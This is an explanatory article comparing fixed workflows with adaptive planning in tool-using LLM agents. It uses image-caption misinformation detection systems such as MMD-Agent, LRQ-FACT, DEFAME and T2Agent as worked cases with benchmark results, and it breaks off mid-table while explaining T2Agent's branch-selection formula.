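# Fixed workflows and adaptive planning in tool-using LLM agents: how each works and how reliable each is

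## Fixed workflows, tool-using agents and who decides the next step

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. It cannot search the web or open a file on its own, so developers connect it to tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search or a detector that scores how likely an image is to be synthetic. When a task needs several steps, a developer can write their order into the code beforehand, which makes the system a fixed workflow (also called a static pipeline or predefined workflow). Or the developer can let the model's output determine each next step, which makes the system an agent.

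The choice affects accuracy, cost and how often the system gives the same answer twice. Checking posts that pair a picture with a caption is a good case for comparing the two designs, because researchers have built fixed, automatically searched and trained systems for it and scored them on one benchmark. The task is also useful for comparison because it is hard to say in advance which tool should run first or whether all of them need to run, since the falsehood may be in the caption, in the picture or in a mismatch between them.

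### What happens in a tool call

When a model "uses a tool", it only writes text, and other code runs the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs for each. The model can answer in prose or write a structured request, which is the tool call. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request names a tool, get_weather, and fills in a city and a temperature unit. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the function and gets back "15 degrees". The code then adds this result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again, which continues from there without ever receiving the function's own code.

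OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps: send the tools, receive a call, run the code, send back the output, and receive either an answer or more calls. OpenAI adds that the tool definitions enter the model's input as text, so they use up context and the developer pays for them on every request.

Errors reach the model by the same route. If the weather service is down, the code can return an error message instead of a temperature, and the model generates its next output with that message in its context. If the model left out a required argument, it will usually correct the call after receiving an error message. Anthropic expects its model Claude to make two or three such attempts before apologizing to the user.

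An agent loop repeats this exchange. As long as the model's reply contains a tool call, the code runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. Saying that a model "chooses" a step means only that its output determines what the code runs next.

### Anthropic's distinction and its advice

In December 2024 Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic published a definition that became widely cited. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, workflows are systems "where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths", while in agents the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The post lists five workflow patterns:

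- Prompt chaining: each model call works on the output of the one before, with optional checks in code between them.
- Routing: a first call, or an ordinary classifier, sorts the input, and code sends it to a prompt written for that kind of input.
- Parallelization: several calls run at once, on separate parts of a task or on the same task for a vote.
- Orchestrator and workers: one model splits the task into subtasks, others carry them out, and the first combines the results.
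- Evaluator and optimizer: one call writes a draft, another criticizes it, and the pair repeats.

The post lists the orchestrator as a workflow, but by the post's own definition it is at least as much an agent. The code only requires that the task be split, delegated and combined. According to the post, the model chooses the subtasks while the task runs.

Schluntz and Zhang advised developers to start with the simplest thing that works. In their experience, a single model call with retrieved documents and a few examples was enough for many applications. They recommended workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability mattered, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody could foresee the number of steps. They warned that agents cost more and that errors can compound.

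Developers are still advised to start simple, but the simple starting point is now often a single agent, which in 2024 was what they moved to when simpler designs weren't enough. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) tells developers to try a pipeline first as a single agent, with the steps written into its prompt, and to split it into a workflow only if the agent can't handle the task reliably. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft likewise recommends trying simpler patterns first and reserving workflows for cases that need a guaranteed order. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and advised merging some subagents (helper agents to which a main agent delegates) back into one main loop.

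Part of the reason is that the loop has become easier to get. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how developers first had to write their own loop, then could reuse the one inside the company's coding tool, and can now rent a hosted one. The other reason is that hand-built structure can become unnecessary as models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the April 2026 post that introduced the hosted service, gives an example from a harness, the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so the company's engineers made the harness clear the context from time to time. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't have the problem, so the resets were no longer useful. All of this is vendors' advice drawn from their own products and customers, and it should carry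 less weight than a controlled comparison.

### One photograph, two designs

Suppose a post shows people wading through a flooded street, captioned "Central Lisbon, this morning". The photograph is real but dates from 2019 and shows another city. A developer has four tools: an image detector, a reverse image search that finds earlier copies of a picture, a web search and a page reader.

A fixed workflow for this task might run as follows.

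| Step | What happens | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model reads the caption and writes out the claim to check: flooding in central Lisbon today | Developer chose the step; model chose the wording |
| 2 | Code runs the image detector, which finds no sign of synthesis | Developer |
| 3 | Code runs the reverse image search, which finds a copy from 2019 | Developer |
| 4 | Code searches the web for the claim from step 1 and finds reports of heavy rain in Lisbon | Developer chose the step; model's wording set the query |
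| 5 | The model receives all the results and answers "real photograph, false context" | Developer chose the step; model chose the verdict |
| 6 | Code stops | Developer |

The other design uses ReAct, the standard form of the agent loop, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*. The model writes a thought and then an action, the code carries out the action and returns an observation, and the cycle repeats.

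| Step | What happens | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, thought | The picture could be older than the caption, so earlier copies would help | Model |
| 1, action | Reverse image search | Model |
| 1, observation | A copy from 2019 on a news site; the search result names no place | Nobody: the tool returns it |
| 2, thought | The date already contradicts the caption, but the article may give the place | Model |
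| 2, action | Open the article with the page reader | Model |
| 2, observation | The article places the flood in another city | Nobody: the tool returns it |
| 3, thought | This is enough for a verdict | Model |
| 3, action | Finish, with the answer "real photograph, false context" | Model |

Both designs get this post right. The loop skipped two tools that it turned out not to need and opened an article, which the developer's script had no step for. The workflow may do better on a synthetic image with no earlier copies online, because it runs its detector on every post, while the loop runs the detector only if the model calls it.

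Opening the article is a small case of adaptive planning, which means choosing or revising steps during the task, based on what earlier steps returned. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between static and dynamic workflows in *Deep Research Agents*, a survey of systems that research a question and write a report. Static workflows follow a pipeline that people defined by hand, while dynamic ones can restructure the task in response to feedback. They say static workflows are easy to build, but each new kind of task needs its own pipeline.

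### ReAct in more detail

Formally, at step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of its observations o and actions a so far. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds that for an LLM agent the policy is the model's own parameters. In a fixed workflow, the position in the script, rather than such a policy, determines which tool is used.

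Yao and colleagues expanded the set of actions an agent can choose from. If A is the set of actions an agent can take in the outside world, ReAct lets it choose from A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside and so returns no observation, but it stays in the context and influences every later choice.

They tested the idea by prompting Google's PaLM-540B, without further training, with a few hand-written trajectories (full records of a run). On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to verify against Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy, against 58.9% for the same loop without thoughts and 56.3% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more pages, ReAct scored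 27.4%, slightly below chain-of-thought's 29.4%.

Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories, half from ReAct and half from chain-of-thought. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's. ReAct's reasoning errors included a fault specific to its loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

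Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts themselves improve performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts on AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, and attributed performance to how closely the prompt's worked examples resembled the task. Even replacing words with synonyms affected the results. This is a serious objection to the 2022 prompting method, but it applies less to the loop as developers run it now, because vendors train models to make tool calls and the prompt doesn't need worked examples.

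### Between the two ends

Most real systems mix the designs. Microsoft describes a spectrum from a single agent that picks every step to code that decides everything without a model. In the middle, code fixes the order of the steps and an agent works inside one of them. The photograph workflow would be this kind of system if step 4 became "find out what happened in Lisbon today" and a small agent loop ran as many searches as necessary before returning control to the script.

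An agent can also contain a workflow. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an undated community post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the example of an agent that calls a whole scripted routine as a single tool. It also offers the best test for doubtful cases, which is who controls the next action at run time. A system with loops, branches, retries and votes is still a workflow if the developer wrote down every branch and stopping condition beforehand. A plan that a model drafts and code then executes without deviation is also a script. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* gives a usable rule for deciding which parts to script, which is to use code where the control flow is predictable and direct tool calls where each result needs fresh judgment from the model.

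Hybrids of fixed workflows and agent loops date back to ReAct. Yao and colleagues got their best prompted results by combining the ReAct loop with a vote over 21 chain-of-thought answers, using a rule in code to switch between them. One version started with the loop and fell back on the vote if the loop reached its step limit. The other started with the vote and ran the loop only if no answer won half of the samples. The first scored 35.1% on HotpotQA and the second 64.6% on FEVER, both better than ReAct alone.

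### A fixed order does not fix the output

The order of steps in a fixed workflow is deterministic, but the output may not be, because a model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the model should always produce the most likely token, "at least theoretically".

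In practice, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes this to hardware effects such as concurrency on graphics processors, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the variation by repeatedly sending identical prompts at temperature zero. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and llama3.1-8b, a small open model, did so in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer.

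Different wording does not always change the verdict. In the GPT-5 experiment, three runs of the same task all succeeded about 96% of the time, although the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for 10 of the 43 requirements. In a workflow, however, one step's wording becomes the next step's input. If step 1 of the photograph check writes "flood in Lisbon" on one run and "flooding in Baixa, Lisbon" on another, step 4 searches for something different and the final call receives different evidence.

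An agent has all of this variation, and its steps can also differ between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. For developers who need exact repeatability, *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests running an open model on their own machines under controlled conditions, or storing the model's responses and reusing them.

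### Order, toolkit and stopping rule

"Fixed" can refer to the order of steps, the toolkit (the set of available tools) or the rule for stopping. The first photograph system fixes all three. On FEVER, ReAct let the model choose the order but fixed the toolkit at three actions. The stopping rule was partly fixed, because the model could finish whenever it produced an answer but the code cut it off after five steps, or seven on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues found that only about 1% of the trajectories with correct answers used every step allowed, so the caps did little harm.

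Other combinations are common. An evaluator-optimizer pair always drafts and then critiques, but the number of rounds often depends on a model's evaluation, so the developer can't predict what a run will cost. Anthropic therefore recommends setting a maximum number of rounds before starting. The set of available tools can also change during a run. For example, OpenAI lets newer models search a large collection of tools and load the relevant ones.

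A study may compare a workflow that has two tools and one pass with an agent that has six tools and twenty steps. If the agent performs better, the extra tools or steps may be the reason, so the result doesn't show that letting the model choose the order helped.

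## How a fixed detection pipeline works and where it fails

MMD-Agent checks posts that pair a picture with a caption. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced it alongside the benchmark of the same name, as a baseline for other researchers to beat. Despite the word "Agent", it is a fixed workflow because its developers control which action comes next. They split the task into three checks, which run in the same order for every post.

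### The benchmark

MMFakeBench contains 11,000 image-text pairs, 1,000 in a validation set and 10,000 in a test set. Each pair has one of four labels.

| Label | Share | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 30% | Nothing | A news photograph with its original caption |
| Text distortion | 30% | The caption is false and the picture supports it | A rumor that the musician Carlos Santana is a US president, with a generated picture of him at a White House podium |
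| Image distortion | 10% | The caption is true but the picture shows something false | A caption about boats on the Thames, with a generated picture in which the Queen's face appears in the river |
| Cross-modal mismatch | 30% | Each is acceptable alone, but they don't belong together | A caption about a politician, with a photograph of the same person at another event |

The false captions come from fact-checking sites, from ChatGPT and from FEVER, the set of claims on which Yao and colleagues tested ReAct.

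Earlier detectors mostly looked for one kind of falsehood, and their developers tested them on data containing only that kind. In MMFakeBench, the system receives a picture and its caption but, like a moderator looking at a suspicious post, isn't told which kind to look for. People find this task hard too. When Liu and colleagues gave 80 participants 50 posts each, the participants chose the right label 37.9% of the time.

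Each pair has only one label, even when more than one thing is wrong with it. The Santana post has a false caption and a fabricated picture, but it is labeled text distortion. This convention matters for the order of the checks.

### The three checks

MMD-Agent runs on a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Liu and colleagues write the decision at stage t as dₜ = M(Rₜ, Oₜ, aₜ), where M is the model, Rₜ is its written reasoning, Oₜ is what an outside source returned and aₜ is the action.

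The pipeline checks the caption first, using Wikipedia as its outside source. According to the *MMFakeBench* project page, the model names the key entity in the caption, the system retrieves knowledge about it, and the model writes a factual analysis. The model then uses all of this to judge whether the caption is true.

Next, the model checks the picture for content that conflicts with the facts, such as a face in a river. The pipeline has no separate image detector, so this check depends on what the model itself can recognize. Finally, the model compares the picture with the caption.

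The final label shows which check found a problem, and a post that passes all three is labeled "real". Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the remaining checks run after one finds a falsehood.

### One post and four faults

One post in the benchmark has a caption stating that Mitt Romney announced Paul Ryan as his running mate in front of the battleship USS Wisconsin, in Norfolk, Virginia, on August 11, 2012. The caption is true. The picture shows someone on an outdoor stage facing a crowd, with no ship in view, and the correct label is mismatch. The post is a case study in *T2Agent* (2025), which introduces a system that searches over possible checks while it runs.

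If all goes well, MMD-Agent classifies this post correctly. The caption check finds the announcement on Wikipedia, the picture check finds an ordinary crowd scene, and the consistency check detects that the ship is missing. But the same post shows four ways the design can fail.

First, the pipeline runs unnecessary steps on this post, such as the picture check. T2Agent reached the right label without one. MMD-Agent runs the same steps on obvious cases as on hard ones. Using the open model LLaVA-1.6-34B, Liu and colleagues found that MMD-Agent took an average of 49 seconds per post, compared with 6 seconds for direct prompting (a single call to the model with no tools).

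The absence of a ship is weak evidence, since the photographer may have been facing the other way. A reverse image search might settle the matter by finding where the picture first appeared, but MMD-Agent can only consult Wikipedia. Wikipedia helps when it covers the claim. When Liu and colleagues removed it, LLaVA's F1 score on text distortion fell from 37.6 to 18.0. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of posts given a label that are labeled correctly, and recall, the share of posts that should have the label that receive it.) But they also found that Wikipedia often had nothing useful on rumors from fact-checking sites or from ChatGPT.

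The gap is also clear for images. In *MM-VeriAgent*, a paper on training a model to choose its own tools, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on an even mix of real posts and posts with distorted images. The model alone was right 66% of the time, while a specialized detector of AI-generated images was right 94% of the time. Not every detector helps, and an older one scored only 31% on the same test. Liu and colleagues had earlier put three specialized detectors into MMD-Agent's three stages, and the results were much worse than with LLaVA. A missing tool is a fault of the toolkit, which a developer can fix by adding a good detector as another step while keeping the order fixed.

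An early mistake is harder to repair. Suppose the Wikipedia article on Ryan doesn't mention the ship and the model judges the caption false. The post then gets the label "text distortion", and the consistency check can't change it.

Liu and colleagues' results show this lock-in, although they don't discuss it in those terms. They started with the pipeline's three stages but no written reasoning or lookups, then added these to one stage at a time. The table gives LLaVA's F1 score for each label.

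| Version | Real | Text distortion | Image distortion | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 58.5 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 38.6 |
| Three bare stages | 45.8 | 16.5 | 32.5 | 49.0 |
| Reasoning and lookup added to the caption check | 46.4 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 47.2 |
| Reasoning also added to the picture check | 46.8 | 37.6 | 61.7 | 48.6 |
| Reasoning also added to the consistency check | 51.1 | 37.6 | 61.7 | 49.2 |

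A much better picture check nearly doubled the score on image distortion but left the text distortion score unchanged at 37.6. A better consistency check then changed neither score. This is expected if later checks only decide about posts that earlier checks let through.

The order of the checks therefore matters a great deal. *T2Agent* reports MMD-Agent's accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-4o in three orders. The default order, which checks the caption, then the picture, then consistency, scored 61.6%. Starting with the picture scored 50.3%, and starting with consistency scored 49.7%. The default likely scores higher because it matches the way the benchmark assigns labels. A pipeline that looks at the picture first will probably call the Santana post an image distortion, which is reasonable but counts as wrong. A developer working with unlabeled real-world posts has no such labeling convention to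 guide the choice of order.

The pipeline did far worse on AMG, another benchmark of image-text news, with five kinds of falsehood. Its test set contains 973 posts, of which 575 are real. MMD-Agent with GPT-4o labeled 30.6% correctly, while a program that always answered "real" would have scored 59%. That is about 298 correct answers, so the pipeline mislabeled at least 277 of the real posts. *T2Agent* attributes the low score to the propagation of early errors. Missing tools may also have contributed, because some AMG posts are false only in their date and MMD-Agent cannot date a picture.

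The pipeline also can't go back for more evidence when it has too little. T2Agent did go back in its run on the Romney post. The model first asked what the picture showed, and the description mentioned a stage and a crowd but didn't make clear whether there was a ship. The model answered "mismatch" anyway. The system's scoring step gave that attempt only 0.2, so the search continued. On a later attempt, the model asked directly whether any naval ships were visible. The answer was no, and this attempt scored 0.8.

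MMD-Agent does not score its confidence and cannot return to an earlier check. It would probably have answered "mismatch" based on the first description. That answer would have been correct but poorly supported, so this post illustrates the fault without showing it cause a wrong answer. A developer could add a retry rule, such as a second search whenever the model reports low confidence. The workflow would still be fixed, and the developer would have to anticipate which kinds of doubt should trigger a retry and what to look up.

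### Compared with direct prompting

Despite these faults, the pipeline usually performs better than a single call to the same model. The next table gives accuracy and macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels.

| Backbone model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, MMD-Agent | Macro-F1, direct | Macro-F1, MMD-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.3% | 41.3% | 25.0 | 43.5 |
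| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 40.4% | 48.7% | 25.7 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4V | 54.0% | 62.1% | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 61.6% | 49.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.4% | 65.2% | 50.6 | 65.5 |

The LLaVA and GPT-4V results are from Liu and colleagues, and the Qwen and GPT-5-mini results are from Li and colleagues. The GPT-4o row needs more care because it combines results from two papers. The direct prompting score comes from *Can LLMs Improve Multimodal Fact-Checking by Asking Relevant Questions?* (Beigi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), and the pipeline's score comes from *T2Agent*.

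The two papers appear to use the same test items. Both describe 1,000 validation items, with 300 real posts, 300 text distortions, 100 image distortions and 300 mismatches. The benchmark's validation set has the same size and proportions, so both must have used all of it. The prompts and the version of GPT-4o may still differ. A gap of 0.7 percentage points is seven posts in a thousand, too few to show a gain in accuracy.

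Beigi and colleagues observed that GPT-4o, prompted directly, called most posts either real or mismatched. A pipeline that asks about the caption and the picture separately forces the model to consider the other labels too, which helps explain the 12-point gain in macro-F1. Image distortions are only a tenth of the posts but count for a quarter of macro-F1, so a model that misses them loses little accuracy but a lot of macro-F1.

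With the pipeline, LLaVA's macro-F1 rose by 24.2 points. Its F1 on image distortion rose from 0 to 61.7, which alone accounts for 15.4 of those points. Its F1 on real posts fell from 58.5 to 51.1, so the pipeline changed which mistakes the model made as well as how many.

The benefit nearly disappears for a strong model when the task is only to decide whether a post is real or fake. With GPT-4V, the pipeline raised accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8% on the validation set but lowered it from 76.4% to 75.0% on the much larger test set. GPT-5-mini gained more, from 78.6% to 82.1%. Answering "fake" every time would score 70%, since 70% of the posts are fake.

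The GPT-5-mini result is the best evidence for the pipeline, because one team tested the model both with direct prompting and in the pipeline, and four-way accuracy was almost 12 points higher in the pipeline. But a better model can improve accuracy more than a pipeline does. Li and colleagues also prompted GPT-5.5, a larger OpenAI model from 2026, directly, and it reached 71.8%, higher than MMD-Agent with any of the five models in the table.

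### LRQ-FACT: all the evidence before one verdict

Beigi and colleagues built a different fixed workflow, called LRQ-FACT, around the questions a human fact-checker would ask. It works as follows.

1. A language model reads the text of the post, without seeing the picture, and writes five questions about what the picture should show and five about the facts.
2. A vision-language model describes the picture and answers the five visual questions from the picture alone.
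3. Code searches Google for the text, collects the top ten sources and finds the passages relevant to each factual question. A language model answers from those passages.
4. A final call receives the text, the picture, the description and all ten questions with their answers. It returns real or fake, the type of falsehood and an explanation.

The developers call the last step a "rule-based decision-maker", but the rules are instructions in a prompt and the model still produces the verdict.

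On the Romney post, the caption would naturally lead to a question about whether a warship is visible, so LRQ-FACT might find in one pass the evidence that T2Agent found on a later attempt. LRQ-FACT also has no early verdict to lock in, because a doubtful answer about the caption reaches the final call with everything else, and the model can discount it. Lock-in therefore comes from deciding stage by stage, and a developer can avoid it without letting the model choose the order of the steps.

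With GPT-4o, LRQ-FACT reached 70.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 71.6, about ten points above MMD-Agent on both. Some of that advantage must come from using Google, which covers far more rumors than Wikipedia does. But LRQ-FACT still scored 65.5% when the web search was switched off and the model answered from memory, which is more than MMD-Agent scored with its Wikipedia lookup. These results again come from different papers, but they suggest that a fixed pipeline works better when it collects evidence before judging than when it makes three verdicts in a row.

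Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that they never tried random questions as a control. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the relevance of the questions and how much from extra model calls and searching.

The questions also led LRQ-FACT to recognize fewer of the real and mismatched posts than direct prompting did. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming more cautious about confirming a claim, which they compare with the scrutiny of human checkers. On a platform where most posts are honest, this caution would cause many false alarms. A benchmark in which 70% of the posts are fake understates that problem.

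The benefit varied with the data, too. On DGM4, a collection of manipulated news posts, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 62.3%. On Factify, where each claim comes with a reference document, it rose only from 71.2% to 73.1%. One version that used a single kind of question and no retrieval scored 68.7% on Factify, below direct prompting. A fixed workflow runs the same steps on every dataset, even though a step that helps on one can lower accuracy on another.

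LRQ-FACT still has the other faults. It answers ten questions about every post, however simple. It has no reverse image search or specialized image detector. The final call has to produce a verdict even if the ten answers are inconclusive.

### What a fixed order does well

Fixed stages are easy to inspect. Each one leaves a written result in a known place, so a developer can see where a wrong label came from and measure the stages separately. In Liu and colleagues' tests, text distortion was the weakest category with LLaVA, at 37.6, but the strongest with GPT-4V, at 67.2. A developer using LLaVA would therefore know to improve the caption check first.

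The developer can calculate a fixed pipeline's maximum cost beforehand because the number of steps is limited. LRQ-FACT always answers ten questions, and MMD-Agent makes at most three checks. A fixed pipeline can still be slow, as the 49 seconds per post show, but it can cost much less than planning. *T2Agent* reports that running MMD-Agent with GPT-4o on MMFakeBench cost $344, while T2Agent's own search cost $1,637.

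The most important advantage is that the model can't skip a check. LRQ-FACT runs every check on every post, and MMD-Agent can label a post "real" only after it passes all three of its checks. The checks may be poor, but a developer who must show that every approved picture went through an image check can rely on the code to guarantee it.

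## Planning while the task runs

A fixed pipeline such as MMD-Agent can't look for more evidence when it has too little, unless its developer wrote a rule for that case. A basic agent loop like ReAct can look for more, but it picks one action at a time and follows a single line of inquiry. Two fact-checking systems, DEFAME and T2Agent, plan more than ReAct does. DEFAME plans a set of actions, gathers the evidence and plans again if it can't reach a verdict. T2Agent keeps several lines of inquiry open and scores them to decide which one to continue.

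### Plan, gather evidence and plan again

Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, describe a system that checks claims with or without a picture. It keeps a written report of the check so far, and every call to the model includes that report. A check has six stages:

1. Plan: the model proposes actions with four tools, which are web search, image search, reverse image search and a geolocation tool that estimates which country a picture comes from.
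2. Execute: code runs the actions. Each search returns up to three pages, and the code leaves out the major fact-checking sites, where the answer might already be published.
3. Summarize: the model adds the useful findings to the report and drops the rest.
4. Develop: the model reasons step by step about the claim and notes any gaps in the evidence.
5. Verdict: the model picks a label. If the label is "not enough information", code returns to stage 1.
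6. Justify: the model writes a short explanation for readers.

The loop ends at the first verdict other than "not enough information", or after three rounds. Much of DEFAME is a fixed workflow, because the developers wrote the order of the stages and the rule for going back. The model's output determines which tools run, what they search for and whether there is another round. The model plans each new round after reading the earlier results, so the developers don't have to foresee what a second search should look for.

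One of the test claims is a picture captioned "Slovakian Prime Minister Robert Fico being dragged into a car after being shot." GPT-4o, reasoning step by step without tools, called the claim false because it had no evidence for it. DEFAME ran a reverse image search and a web search and found reports of the shooting from CNN and Al Jazeera. Its geolocation tool wrongly suggested Poland or the Czech Republic, but DEFAME discounted this and correctly judged the claim true.

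Braun and colleagues tested DEFAME on four benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the backbone model. The table gives accuracy.

| Benchmark | Claims | GPT-4o, direct | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Text only | 62.1% | 70.5% |
| MOCHEG | Text, with evidence in text and pictures | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| VERITE (true or false) | Pictures with captions | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| ClaimReview2024+ | Text, or text with a picture | 35.2% | 69.7% |

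The first three benchmarks contain claims that fact-checkers covered before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model may have seen some of the answers. To avoid this, Braun and colleagues built ClaimReview2024+ from 300 claims that were fact-checked after that date. GPT-4o alone does badly on these claims, and DEFAME nearly doubles its accuracy.

Most of that gain comes from having tools at all. Braun and colleagues also tested a version without planning, which ran every tool once on a fixed schedule. It scored 68.0% on ClaimReview2024+, only 1.7 points below the full system. The next table compares both versions with one limited to a single round. The search counts and times are for VERITE, and the times are approximate.

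| Version | MOCHEG | VERITE | ClaimReview2024+ | Searches per claim | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DEFAME | 59.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% | 2.2 | 4 min 14 s |
| Fixed schedule | 58.7% | 83.0% | 68.0% | 5.2 | 5 min 11 s |
| One round only | 47.7% | 82.8% | 63.3% | 2.0 | 2 min 47 s |

Letting the model choose the actions hardly changed accuracy. The differences were 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7 points, while the full system's results varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.5 and 2.5 points. Planning cut the number of searches by more than half, but model fees fell only from 14 to 13 cents per claim.

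Going back for more evidence mattered more. Without it, accuracy fell by 11.5 points on MOCHEG and 6.4 on ClaimReview2024+. On VERITE it fell by only 1.1 points, perhaps because one reverse image search often settles whether a picture belongs with its caption. Removing reverse image search lowered VERITE accuracy by 10.2 points, far more than removing either kind of planning.

The rule for going back works only if the model detects that it lacks evidence. Braun and colleagues examined 119 of DEFAME's errors and found that premature judgment was a common cause. The model sometimes answered "supported" as soon as it found a picture that fitted the claim, even if it wasn't the picture in the post. On MOCHEG, DEFAME also tended to give a definite verdict where the correct label was "not enough information". In these cases, the code does not start another round.

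Planning also requires a model that can write valid plans. LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, often wrote its proposed actions in the wrong format, so the code ran fewer of them. It averaged 0.9 searches per claim and scored 32.6% on ClaimReview2024+.

Other studies report gains for planning agents without separating the effect of planning from the effect of the tools. *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (Cui, Huang et al., 2025) describes a text-only agent that writes a plan for each claim and revises it as results come in, for example by changing the search terms. The agent reached 89.7% on the news benchmark FakeNewsNet, against 85.1% for GPT-4o alone. The experiments removed the tools one at a time but didn't test the same tools with a fixed plan.

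*CompAgent* (Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) compared a planning agent with a fixed router on the related task of checking whether images break content rules. On one benchmark, the agent's F1 score for unsafe images was 0.93, against 0.61 for the router. But one of the agent's tools was LlavaGuard, a model trained for that benchmark, which scored 0.91 on its own. On a second benchmark, where LlavaGuard was much weaker, the agent scored 0.76 and the router 0.63. This gap is smaller but still large, and it is better evidence for planning.

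### Tree search, one branch per kind of falsehood

DEFAME follows one line of inquiry and extends it if necessary. *T2Agent* (AAAI 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo also use. A game program builds a tree of possible moves, plays out some sequences of moves, and uses the results to decide which part of the tree to explore next. In T2Agent, the moves are steps in an investigation, and the first level of the tree has one branch for each possible source of falsehood.

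On MMFakeBench there are three branches, each with its own small set of tools. The caption branch can search Wikipedia and Google. The picture branch can call a vision-language model that looks for impossible content. The match branch, which compares the picture with the caption, can ask questions about the picture and identify people and objects in it. Inside each branch, the model works in a ReAct loop, but the developers still decided some of the order by prompting the model to try Wikipedia before Google.

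*T2Agent* illustrates its search with a picture of a man captioned "The bust of Queen Nefertiti of Egypt in Berlin Neues Museum".

1. Initial weights: the model reads the post and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely each kind of falsehood is. The prompt includes rules of thumb, such as that a caption rich in information is more likely to be the problem.
2. Selection: code computes a score for each branch and picks the highest. Here it picks the caption.
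3. Expansion: the model proposes possible next steps, two at a time in the reported experiments. One of them is to look up "Nefertiti Bust" on Wikipedia, which has no entry under that name.
4. Simulation: the model continues along this path until it gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. A game program can play out a line cheaply, but here every step needs a model call and usually a tool call. The first attempt reaches the limit without an answer.
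5. Backpropagation: the model scores the attempt, and code updates the average value of every node on the path. The next selection uses these new values.
6. Pruning: on the second attempt, the model looks up "Nefertiti" and finds that the bust is in the Neues Museum. It answers that the caption is true, with high confidence, so code closes the caption branch.

On the third attempt, the search moves to the match branch. The model detects a man in the picture and answers "mismatch" with high enough confidence to end the search.

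The model gives each attempt a trajectory score Sᵀ for the reasoning along the path and a confidence score Sᶜ for how well the evidence supports the answer. The attempt's value is their weighted average, V = αSᵀ + (1 − α)Sᶜ, with α set to 0.5. The first attempt on the caption scored 0.3 for trajectory and 0 for confidence, so V = 0.15. The second scored 0.9 on both, so V = 0.9. Backpropagation then gives the caption branch the average of the two values, 0.525.

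### How the search picks a branch

The search has to choose between continuing a promising branch and trying a neglected one. The usual rule for this is called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. For a branch s with average value V(s) and N(s) visits, whose parent has had N(p) visits, the standard score is

UCT(s) = V(s) + C √( ln N(p) / N(s) ).

The first term favors branches that have produced good results, and the second, weighted by the constant C, favors branches with few visits. N(s) is zero for an unvisited branch, so programs treat its score as infinite and try every branch once before returning to any.

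*T2Agent* changes the formula to

UCT(s) = V(s) / (N(s) + 1) + C √( ln(N(p) + 1) / (N(s) + 1) ).

Adding 1 to the visit counts gives an unvisited branch a finite score. Suppose the model's initial weights serve as the starting values V. Before the first attempt, N(p) and the logarithm are both 0, so each branch's score equals its weight, and the search starts with the branch that the model rated most suspicious.

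Suppose the search has visited the caption branch once and got a value of 0.7, which is too low to settle it. The other two branches, with weights of 0.1 and 0.2, are unvisited. The reported experiments used C = 2. The last column shows a smaller constant for comparison.

| Branch | Visits | V | Standard UCT, C = 2 | T2Agent, C = 2 | T2Agent, C = 0.5 |
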